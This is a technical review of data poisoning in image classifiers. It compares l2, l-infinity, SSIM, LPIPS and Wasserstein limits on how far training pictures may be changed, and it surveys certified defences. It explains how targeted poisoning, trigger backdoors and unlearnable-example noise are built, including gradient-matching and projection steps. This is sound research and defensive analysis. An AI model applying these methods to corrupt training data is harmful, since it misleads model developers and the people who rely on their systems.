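# Perceptual and Wasserstein limits on training-data corruption, compared with l2 and l-infinity bounds

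## How training data are corrupted and how the change is limited

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model misbehave. The risk arises whenever developers train on data they did not produce themselves, especially pictures and text scraped from the web. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Much of the later work on small, hidden changes concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

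Such a classifier is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that takes pixel values as input and returns a probability for each class. To train it, the developer supplies pictures labelled by class and a loss function that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. An optimisation procedure computes which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this many times. A network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so the developer tests it on pictures held back from training. The share it classifies correctly is its test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%, and an ordinary modern network reaches about 95%.

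### Three kinds of poisoning

Targeted poisoning aims to make a network misclassify one chosen test picture. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained the last layer of a network that tells dogs from fish, after adding a single altered picture to the training data. The picture looked like an ordinary member of its class and carried the correct label, but it produced nearly the same activations as the target, a picture from the other class. Learning the altered picture's label therefore led the network to give the target that label too. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried, partly because there were more trainable weights than training pictures, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. When they retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures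 and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

A backdoor is activated by a trigger rather than by one particular picture. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it. The classifier's accuracy on signs without the note dropped by less than 1%, so it would have passed a routine check. The attacker must plant the trigger in training pictures and later show it to the finished model.

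Availability poisoning lowers a classifier's overall accuracy. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) trained a second network to produce faint noise for every training picture and left all labels correct. A classifier trained on the noisy version of CIFAR-10 scored 28.8% on clean test pictures, against 77.3% when trained on clean data. When given the noise alone, their classifiers named the right class between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. They had learned to classify by the noise, which clean test pictures do not contain.

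Terms vary a little. NIST also counts label flipping, where the attacker mislabels examples, as a route to availability poisoning. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "delusive attack" for the version with correct labels and slightly altered pictures.

### Owners who poison their own pictures

Many of the people now working on availability poisoning want to protect pictures. Someone who posts a selfie cannot stop a company from scraping it into a training set, but they can alter the photo first so that a model gains nothing from it. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) named this idea and introduced its first method, error-minimising noise, which adds to each picture a faint pattern chosen to bring the loss close to zero. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so a picture whose loss is already close to zero hardly changes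 them, and the model learns little from it. With this noise on every CIFAR-10 training picture, the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, fell from 94.8% to 19.9%.

Another experiment, closer to the case of someone protecting their own selfies, altered the pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The resulting model recognised clean photos of those 50 people 16% of the time, and of everyone else 86% of the time. The model still did well on the protected people in face verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person, because it had learned from everyone else what distinguishes faces in general.

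Interest in such tools has grown along with the lawsuits over scraped images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, argue that courts and regulators act after the misuse, while an owner can intervene only before release. They also find that researchers have tested most of these protections against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks remains scarce. This literature reverses the usual terms. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, call the owner's noise a "defence" and attempts to learn from the pictures anyway an "attack". The mathematics is the same whatever each side's motives, so it is simplest to call whoever alters the data the attacker and whoever trains on it the defender or learner.

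### How many examples, and how far each one moves

An attacker may face one limit on how many examples they can alter and another on how much they can change each one. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) state both limits in *Witches' Brew*. In one attack, they altered 0.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This was enough to make a freshly trained network misclassify a chosen picture. Feng and colleagues instead let the attacker alter the entire training set. They give the realistic example of an organisation that agrees to release some internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from them.

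The effect of availability poisoning by faint noise depends heavily on the share of examples altered. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a model trained on the full set reached 86.9% test accuracy, compared with 84.3% for training on the clean fifth alone. The altered pictures contributed almost nothing, as intended, but the clean ones were enough to train on. So owners can keep their own pictures from being useful without being able to spoil anyone's model. Results on this kind of poisoning therefore usually assume that the attacker can alter all the data, and the debate over l2, l-infinity, perceptual and Wasserstein limits is about how much each example may be changed.

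The change is limited because an attacker could otherwise succeed without carefully designed noise. Geiping and colleagues point out that someone who wants an otter photo classified as a dog could just insert that photo into the training set with the label "dog". An availability attacker could replace every cat picture with a picture of a truck and keep the label "cat". The labels would then be false even though nobody had changed them, and no training method could recover a cat classifier from data with no cats in them. Every learner fails completely in the worst case over all conceivable training sets, so that worst case is useless for comparing learners.

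A limit on the change keeps each picture so close to the original that its label stays true. Tao and colleagues assume that every input within the permitted distance of a picture has that picture's label. This assumption stands in for a human check. Geiping and colleagues imagine a luggage scanner whose operators look over every training image. The slightly altered images pass a cursory inspection and receive their correct labels, but the trained scanner later fails to flag one particular bag. People who alter their own photos to protect them need the limit for a different reason, because a visibly damaged selfie is no good as a profile picture.

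The perturbation model defines which changes the attacker can make, and the budget, written ε, is the largest change it permits. Researchers set the budget by guessing what a labeller would overlook or a photo's owner would tolerate. Real attackers need not stay within it, so a guarantee that depends on ε is only as reliable as that guess.

### Measuring a change with l2 and l-infinity

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. If an attacker alters a grey picture of three pixels from brightness values (100, 150, 200) to (104, 147, 200), the changes are 4, −3 and 0.

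The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5. The l-infinity distance is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, so here it is 4. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains, an l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel but lets the attacker change all of them by up to that amount.

The l2 and l-infinity distances can rank changes in opposite order. Brightening all three pixels by 4 gives an l-infinity distance of 4 and an l2 distance of about 6.9, while brightening a single pixel by 6 gives 6 for both. An l-infinity limit of 5 therefore allows only the first change, and an l2 limit of 6.5 allows only the second. The gap widens with more pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Shifting each value by 8, which most viewers would hardly notice,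 gives an l2 distance of about 443, whereas changing one value from 0 to 255 gives only 255.

All inputs within distance ε of a picture form a norm ball around it. For three pixels, the l2 ball is a round ball and the l-infinity ball is a cube. Papers often rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, the value that Huang and colleagues use.

A norm ball limits the change to each picture separately. It does not limit how the changes relate across the dataset, which can determine whether the corruption works. Huang and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 in two ways, both within 8/255. When they drew a new pattern for each picture, the network learned about as well as before. When they drew one pattern per class and added it to every picture in that class, the network learned to rely on the pattern and, from roughly the fifteenth pass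 through the data, lost most of its accuracy on clean pictures. Stopping the training early avoided this loss.

### Adversarial training

Tao and colleagues describe availability poisoning as a game with a fixed distance and budget. The attacker changes each training image by at most ε and keeps its label, and the defender trains a model on the changed images. The attacker tries to maximize the model's loss on clean data, while the defender tries to minimize it. The attacker's problem is hard to compute because evaluating each candidate change requires a full training run. Geiping and colleagues note that solving it exactly is infeasible for deep networks, and practical attacks rely on approximations.

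The best-known defence started out as an answer to something else. At test time, a small change to a picture can make a finished network misclassify it, and the altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to withstand them by solving

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

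θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its label, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. S is the set of permitted changes δ, for instance all those whose l-infinity size is at most ε. The inner maximisation searches S for the change that most increases the current network's loss on a picture. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the changed pictures. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only δ = 0.

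Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network either, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. One step reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The step changes every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the ball, the projection Π moves it back into the ball.

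For example, a three-pixel picture might start as (100, 150, 200), with an l-infinity budget of 4 and a step size of 3, and reach (102, 150, 197) after earlier steps. If the signs of the gradient are plus, minus, plus, the next step leads to (105, 147, 200). The first pixel is now 5 away from its original value, so the projection sets it back to 104, giving (104, 147, 200). After several such steps, the altered picture replaces the original in training and keeps its true label. Huang and colleagues make their error-minimising noise with the same step but reverse its sign, so that the loss falls instead of rising.

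Adversarial training also defends against poisoning because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved a picture by at most ε, the clean original lies within ε of the poisoned version, so a network that does well on everything within that distance also does well on the original. Tao and colleagues developed this argument into a proof, using a Wasserstein distance between datasets. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training brought accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 back up to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) later introduced noise that counters the defence by keeping the loss low even during adversarial training. NIST notes that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and that generating altered pictures throughout training takes a lot of computation.

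It also requires the defender to choose S before training begins. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captures which pictures look alike to people. They took the l-infinity ball as a natural candidate and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future work. Which limit best matches what an attacker can do to training pictures: l2 or l-infinity distance, a score of visible change such as SSIM or LPIPS, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much light must move within a picture and how far, or does the same for examples within a dataset? And for which of these limits is there a defense that has been proven to work, or at least shown to work in experiments?

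## Why poisoning research uses l2 and l-infinity bounds

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues justify their l-infinity limit by saying that it "enforces clean-label attacks", meaning that an altered picture still belongs to the class on its label. This is a reason to have some limit, but not specifically an l-infinity one, since a limit on cropping or blur would also keep labels true. The case for norm balls rests on other claims, some much better supported than others. Poisoning researchers adopted norm balls from work on test-time attacks. They are easy to compute with, a shared ε lets people compare results, and a small enough ball contains only changes nobody can see. Researchers have also proved guarantees about them.

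### A rule from test-time attacks

Research on adversarial examples settled on norm balls early. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it by up to ε in some norm. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, but found none. For example, a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the video, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

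The rule fits poisoning only a little better. Gilmer and colleagues list looser requirements that an attacker might face. A "non-suspicious" input only has to look real to a person, and a "content-preserving" change may be obvious as long as the content survives. The operators who check training pictures for a luggage scanner never see the originals, so a poisoned picture only has to look like an ordinary, correctly labelled one. A person who alters a selfie before posting it can compare it with the original, but may well accept a visible change if the photo still looks good. Neither case strictly requires a change too small to notice. The rule's history explains how it entered poisoning research but doesn't justify keeping it.

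Researchers still use norm bounds. Wang, Xue and colleagues note in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (NDSS 2025) that earlier work on unlearnable examples commonly uses the l-infinity norm, and they also limit their own noise by a norm. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (AAAI 2026), reasoning that a capped change preserves an image's quality for human viewers. The usual limits are 8/255 and 16/255. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used both limits in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* to plant backdoors that real objects such as sunglasses activate.

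### Computing with a ball

Projection back into the ball takes one line for either norm. For l-infinity, replace each value of the change δ by

max(−ε, min(δ, ε))

Under an l2 limit of ε, if the length ‖δ‖₂ of a change δ exceeds ε, the attack multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. With a limit of 4, the change (5, −3, 0) becomes (4, −3, 0) under l-infinity. The original change has an l2 length of about 5.8, so under l2 it shrinks to about (3.4, −2.1, 0). There is no formula this simple for making a change fit a limit on SSIM or LPIPS.

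Cheap projection matters because poisoning algorithms do it constantly. Take the attacker in *Witches' Brew* who wants a network to classify an otter photo as a dog. Training on the mislabelled photo would push the network's parameters in some direction, the gradient g_target. Unable to insert that photo, the attacker alters some correctly labelled dog pictures until their average push, g_poison, points the same way. The attacker minimises

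B = 1 − ⟨g_target, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_target‖ · ‖g_poison‖)

which is 0 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Each round applies a random shift, crop or flip to the poisoned pictures, takes one step that reduces B, and projects every change back into the ball. The attacker runs the search several times from random starting points and keeps the set with the lowest B. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, simulated the victim's training instead, and by Geiping and colleagues' count it cost as much as 8,893 passes through the training data. Theirs needs one pretrained network and roughly the time of a single pass.

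Projection is convenient, but Dao and colleagues blame it for visible flaws in poisoned images. Because the algorithm enforces the limit only after each step, it pushes many values to ±ε, adds noise to parts of the picture that don't need it, and leaves a fine speckle that viewers can see at larger budgets. The researchers replaced the hard limit with a soft penalty on large values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. In one face-recognition test at a budget of 8/255, the attack's success rate rose from 51.9% to 97.8%. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when a picture is closer to the original, rose from 29.8 to 36.9 dB.

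PSNR is the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, so it is effectively another l2 distance and weak evidence about what people see. It does fit the diagnosis, because moving every value by the full 8 would give 30.1 dB, so the original attack had apparently used up its budget almost everywhere. In defense of norm balls, the speckle comes from the algorithm, since the ball also contains plenty of smooth changes. But this also means that attacks built on projection may understate what an attacker with the same budget could do.

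### Converting and comparing budgets

If each of a picture's d values may change by up to ε, its l2 change is at most √d · ε. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) calculates that for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 1.74, and 16/255 allows 3.48. A 224 by 224 picture, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so 8/255 allows 12.2. Conversely, an l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about 2.3/255. Spread over the ImageNet picture, it changes each value by about a third of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

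An attacker can concentrate an l2 budget in a small area instead of spreading it across the picture. A budget of 1.74 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, and 12.2 is enough for a 7 by 7 square, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows neither change. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a guarantee for all l2 changes up to 1.74 also covers all l-infinity changes up to 8/255, but the l-infinity guarantee would not cover the whitened pixel.

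A shared ε is very useful for comparing results within a single benchmark, but it is only a rough guide across benchmarks. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, tested a defence against test-time attacks and chose a budget of 16 out of 255 because other ImageNet defences used it. Hong and colleagues started from a poisoning benchmark with a budget of 8 and doubled it, because the attacks succeeded too rarely at 8 to make a serious test. When they gave attackers the matching l2 budget of 3.48, the attacks often did worse than their l-infinity versions, so they raised it to 6.43 for attacks on pretrained networks. Papers also differ in how many pictures the attacker may alter. Hong and colleagues allowed at most 1% of the training set, while Dao and colleagues allowed 5% or 10% of one class.

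### When a ball is small enough to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a small enough norm ball contains only changes nobody can see. But attackers often need a larger ball, and then neither l2 nor l-infinity distance predicts well what a viewer will notice. Cornelius and colleagues show two altered photos, one of a koala and one of the Alps, both with an l-infinity change of 16. The noise is plainly visible in the Alps photo but not in the koala photo, although the koala photo's change is larger in l2. Fur probably hides noise that would show in a smooth sky. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a set of pictures that are all the same l2 distance from one original, yet some look much more different from it than others. Both examples come from test-time research, but a person labelling training pictures would perceive such changes in the same way.

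Lowering ε until even the most visible change goes unnoticed sometimes makes the attack fail. For one pair of people in Dao and colleagues' face data, altering 10% of the target person's photos never worked at 8/255 but worked 99.4% of the time at 16/255. For the other four pairs, the success rate at 8/255 ranged from 22% to 98%. The range of changes that are strong enough to work but too faint to see therefore depends on the case, and nobody can determine it from the budget alone.

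Norm balls also leave out some changes that are hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people will barely notice if a picture is shifted by one pixel, but for most pictures the change is large in every norm. In the extreme case of alternating black and white columns, every value changes by the full 255. A shift alone would make poor poison, because developers routinely shift, crop and flip their training pictures at random, and the attack in *Witches' Brew* has to allow for this. But norm balls might also leave out other kinds of faint change that do more harm.

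A small norm ball is a cautious choice for demonstrating an attack, because an attack that works inside it remains a threat, and any further options the attacker has only make the defender's position worse. When researchers evaluate a defence, the same ball is a lenient test, since success inside it is no evidence that the defence can handle a blurred or shifted picture outside it.

### What researchers have proved

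The best argument for norm balls is that they make proofs about poisoned training possible. Hong and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing, a method from test-time defence. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training picture, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones), train a classifier on the result, and record its prediction for one test picture. They repeat this many times with fresh noise and take a majority vote. If they can say with high confidence that the winning class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then no change to the training set smaller than

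r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for instance, r is about 0.58. To compute such certificates they trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, at 15 seconds each. The classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

Hong and colleagues define r as the sum of the changes to all pictures in the training set, so an attacker who alters 500 pictures by 3.48 each makes a total change of 1,740. Even as a single l2 distance between the original and altered datasets, the change is about 78. The certificate therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the change made by the attacks in their own tests.

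The defence still did well in those tests. Without it, *Witches' Brew* with an l-infinity budget of 16 succeeded 65% of the time. Denoising at σ = 0.1 cut that to 9% but lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%, and σ = 0.25 cut it to 3%, with accuracy at 71.9%. Denoising worked less well against the l2 version of the attack, which still succeeded 54% of the time at σ = 0.1, down from 71%. Hong and colleagues note that real test-time attacks come within a few percentage points of the certified worst case, whereas poisoning attacks fail even at budgets where nothing can be certified. Either current poisoning attacks are much weaker than their budgets allow, or the proof underestimates how much poisoning the defence can withstand. The guarantee also applies only to targeted poisoning, not to backdoors.

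*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could reach under any permitted attack. The attacker may alter up to n examples in each batch by at most ε, and may know everything about the training, including the order of the data. Each interval starts as a single number. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient over every permitted change to the current batch and every parameter value that earlier poisoning might have produced, then widens the intervals to match. If all networks within the final intervals give the same answer for a test picture, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

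The intervals widen quickly. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans without the rarest disease class, then added that class and retrained only the last layer, in batches of 6,000. If an attacker could alter about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 in l-infinity, the guaranteed accuracy fell below what the network had achieved before the retraining. Larger networks made the bounds looser, and the method gives weaker guarantees for more than two classes. The bounds are loose partly because the method assumes an attacker can do the worst possible damage to every parameter at once, which no real attack can.

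Some certificates need no norm. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each, and predicts by a vote among the networks. An attacker who alters a few examples can change only a few votes, however far each example moves. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with their own method on handwritten digits with flipped labels, and their method never did better, although the vote required 3,000 networks. Such a vote guarantees nothing against availability poisoning of every example, because the attacker can then affect every network. Any proof for that case needs a limit on how far the examples move. Sosnin and colleagues do let the attacker alter the whole dataset in one of their settings, a small network that predicts household electricity use.

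Owners of pictures want the opposite kind of certificate, an upper bound on how well a stranger's network can do on clean pictures after training on protected ones. To get one, Wang and colleagues train a network on the protected pictures, add Gaussian noise to its parameters 1,000 times, and measure each noisy copy's accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose a stranger's parameters come from the same noise distribution with its centre moved by an l2 distance of at most η. Then, with probability at least q, the stranger's accuracy is no higher than the level that a share q′ of the original copies stay within, where

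q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, q′ is 0.994, so the bound is about the sixth-best of the 1,000 scores, plus a small allowance for sampling error. The bound was 13.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 1.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where guessing gives 1%.

Here, though, η is a distance between networks, and the theorem doesn't use the pixel budget. A network trained by someone else may also not behave like a random draw from the noise. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their protected CIFAR-10 pictures, then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the clean training set. This raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 72.4%, and most of the recovery needed an l2 parameter change of no more than 1. The same fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 13% for the network used in the certificate, which they had trained to tolerate parameter noise. The certificate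 is sound for that network and its noisy copies, but it gives little protection against someone who trains in the usual way and has some clean pictures.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, and alter the pictures directly by projected gradient steps to raise it. A norm ball is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted changes stays inside it. This lets them prove that with small enough steps the estimate never ends up below its starting value. They do not prove how much it will rise, and the Bayes error of altered pictures does not directly limit accuracy on clean ones.

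The measurements are more impressive than the theorem. A network trained on only the clean half of a CIFAR-10 training set reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half, altered with this noise, lowered accuracy to 69.7%, while adding pictures altered by earlier methods gave 92.5%. This noise therefore harms a learner that has enough clean data, whereas Huang and colleagues' noise only failed to help it.

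### Patterns that repeat across a class

One objection to norm balls is specific to poisoning: they limit the change to each image separately, so they don't account for patterns shared across images. A test-time attacker usually has to fool a network with a single image, so limiting that image limits the whole attack. But a network in training learns from what thousands of images have in common, which is why Huang and colleagues' random noise did harm only when a whole class shared one pattern.

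Wang and colleagues use shared patterns throughout, because the networks behind their certificates did not converge well with a separate pattern for each picture. One-Pixel Shortcut, one of the methods they compare with, picks one pixel for each class and changes only that pixel in all of the class's pictures. The change can be as large as 255/255 in l-infinity, but its l2 size on a CIFAR-10 picture is at most 1.73, just inside the l2 equivalent of 8/255. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on these pictures did little better than guessing.

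This objection doesn't invalidate the proofs, because a guarantee for every combination of changes within the budget also covers identical changes. Adding up the changes over the dataset, as Hong and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish identical changes from varied ones either, since 5,000 copies of one pattern have the same total as 5,000 different patterns of equal size. The objection does count against treating ε as a measure of how dangerous or well hidden a change is. People check pictures one at a time, but a program can examine the whole set. In a face-recognition test by Dao and colleagues, the Spectral Signatures filter, which looks for statistical traces that poisoned examples share, removed 97.3% of the poisoned photos and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to zero. It also removed 19.8% of the clean photos, and three other filters left the success rate at 99.7%.

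## SSIM and LPIPS as measures of visible change

Some tools that protect pictures from unwanted training use a score to limit how visible their changes are. Fawkes uses a score derived from SSIM, the structural similarity index, while Glaze and Nightshade use LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce inside a neural network. A score that matched what people see would fix the main fault of norm balls. Both scores come from research on compressing, restoring and generating images, where nobody was trying to exploit them.

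### SSIM term by term

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is good at picking out the structure of a scene. SSIM compares two grey pictures, x and y, one small window at a time. In each window, μ is the mean brightness and σ² the variance of the pixel values. The covariance σxy is large when x and y are light and dark in the same places. Three terms measure how well the windows agree in brightness, contrast and structure:

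l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or flat. For pixel values between 0 and 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009, values that Wang and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary. They set C₃ to half of C₂, so that the product of the three terms simplifies to

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

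SSIM compares two pictures through an 11 by 11 pixel window, with most of the weight near its centre, that slides across them one pixel at a time. The overall score is the average over all window positions. Identical pictures score 1, and the lowest possible score is just above −1.

DSSIM converts SSIM into a measure of dissimilarity, usually (1 − SSIM)/2. Some work, such as *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* (2020), uses 1 − SSIM instead, which doubles every threshold. *DSSIM* (2022) uses the same name for a version of SSIM for floating-point data, where a higher value means a closer match.

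### Where an SSIM limit leaves room

In a textured window with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01. Only the brightness term changes, and SSIM is 0.6001/0.6101, or about 0.98. Independent noise with variance 0.01 gives the same mean squared error, and so the same l2 distance. It raises the corrupted window's variance to 0.05 and leaves its covariance with the original at 0.04, so SSIM is 0.0809/0.0909, or about 0.89. On a nearly flat window with variance 0.001, the same noise gives an SSIM of 0.0029/0.0129, or about 0.22.

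The reason is a simple identity, which *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* derives. When two windows have the same mean,

1 − SSIM = (mean squared error) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

Apart from brightness, SSIM is squared l2 distance divided by local contrast. If every window must keep an SSIM of at least 0.98, then on the scale from 0 to 255 the attacker can add noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to the textured window but only about 2 to the nearly flat one, or brighten either by about 28. The same noise therefore lowers SSIM less in fur or foliage than in sky. This fits the koala and Alps photos that Cornelius and colleagues compared, where the noise was much more visible in the Alps.

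SSIM allows so much brightening because Wang and colleagues wanted it to measure something closer to damage than to visibility. They altered a photo of boats in five ways with the same mean squared error. Brightening gave an SSIM of 0.99 and contrast stretching 0.92, while blurring gave 0.71 and heavy JPEG compression 0.69. A viewer can easily see the stretched contrast, but they argue that it deserves a high score because a simple formula could almost restore the original. SSIM is therefore good enough when an altered picture only has to look good or pass as ordinary, but it is a poor guide to whether someone who compares the picture with the original will notice a change.

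Because SSIM is averaged over windows, a limit on the average can also allow large changes to a small area. If an attacker replaced a square of roughly 20 by 20 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, the picture's score would still be about 0.98, even if SSIM fell to 0 in every window that touches the square.

SSIM reflects some damage that norms do not. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows a handwritten 3 after two test-time attacks, with l2 changes of 2.69 and 2.67 and nearly equal l-infinity changes. The image from an attack that keeps SSIM high has an SSIM of 0.58 and is easy to read, while the other has an SSIM of 0.39 and is almost unrecognisable.

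### LPIPS layer by layer

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. To compute it, run both pictures through a trained image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG. Each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of activations at each one, one per channel (a channel responds to a particular feature, such as an edge at some angle). Rescale every list to length 1, subtract one picture's lists from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight. Then square the differences, add them up over channels, average over positions, and sum over layers:

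d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x₀)) ‖²

Here aₗₚ is the rescaled list at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed online workers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-generating networks, and the full collection has 484,000 judgements. To fit the weights, they kept the classifier fixed, added a small network that predicts a worker's choice from the two distances, and adjusted the weights (1,152 for AlexNet) to improve the predictions. They did not allow negative weights, since a larger difference in some feature should never reduce the measured distance between two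 pictures. About half the AlexNet weights became zero, including 80% of those in the first layer.

A measure's score is the average share of people who agreed with it on each comparison. A person scores 73.9%, and random guessing scores 50%. LPIPS with AlexNet scored 69.8%, against 63.2% for l2 distance, so it closed about three fifths of the gap between l2 and a human judge. Most of the gain comes from the classifier itself, because AlexNet with equal weights scored 68.9%. SSIM scored 63.1%, no better than l2.

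For hidden poison, whether people notice a change at all matters more than which of two distorted patches they judge closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by showing people two patches for one second each and asking whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test generally did well on the other (correlation 0.93). But the LPIPS weights were fitted only to the closer-patch judgments, and the small added network could compensate for any overall change in scale, so the fitting doesn't tie a particular LPIPS value to the point where people begin to see a change.

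### Why thresholds do not carry over

An LPIPS value depends on which classifier produced the activations, whether the calculation uses fitted weights, and whether it takes the square root of the summed squared differences. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) omits the fitted weights and takes the square root. With the same network and equal weights, a limit of 0.2 on its scale is therefore a limit of 0.04 on the squared scale.

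Published LPIPS cut-offs differ widely. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats pictures as similar below 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3, while *T-MLA* (2025), which describes a test-time attack on image-compression networks, sets the threshold of visibility at 0.01. In *RAID* (2025), test-time attacks within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.09, which is nine times the 0.01 cut-off but less than half the 0.2 one. The standard deviation was 0.07, so the same budget gives very different values on different pictures. At 2/255, successful test-time attacks in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) had a median LPIPS of 0.0063. These last two papers warn that such scores do not establish what a person would see.

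An SSIM limit can't replace an LPIPS limit. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests two versions of an attack. Both leave SSIM at about 0.96, but LPIPS is 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. In *RAID*, a mean LPIPS of 0.24 came with a mean SSIM of only 0.63. Some researchers now avoid relying on any single score. For example, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine scores.

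### Shifts, colours, flat regions and large pictures

SSIM can penalize a one-pixel shift as heavily as a norm does. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) reports an SSIM of −0.996 between a fine black-and-white checkerboard and its negative, which is the same board shifted by one pixel. Hameed and György note that SSIM handles rotations and shifts badly in general. LPIPS does better than SSIM on the ordinary distortions in Zhang and colleagues' data, which include shifts and warps. Its AlexNet version scored 73.9%, compared with 60.3% for SSIM and 80.8% for people.

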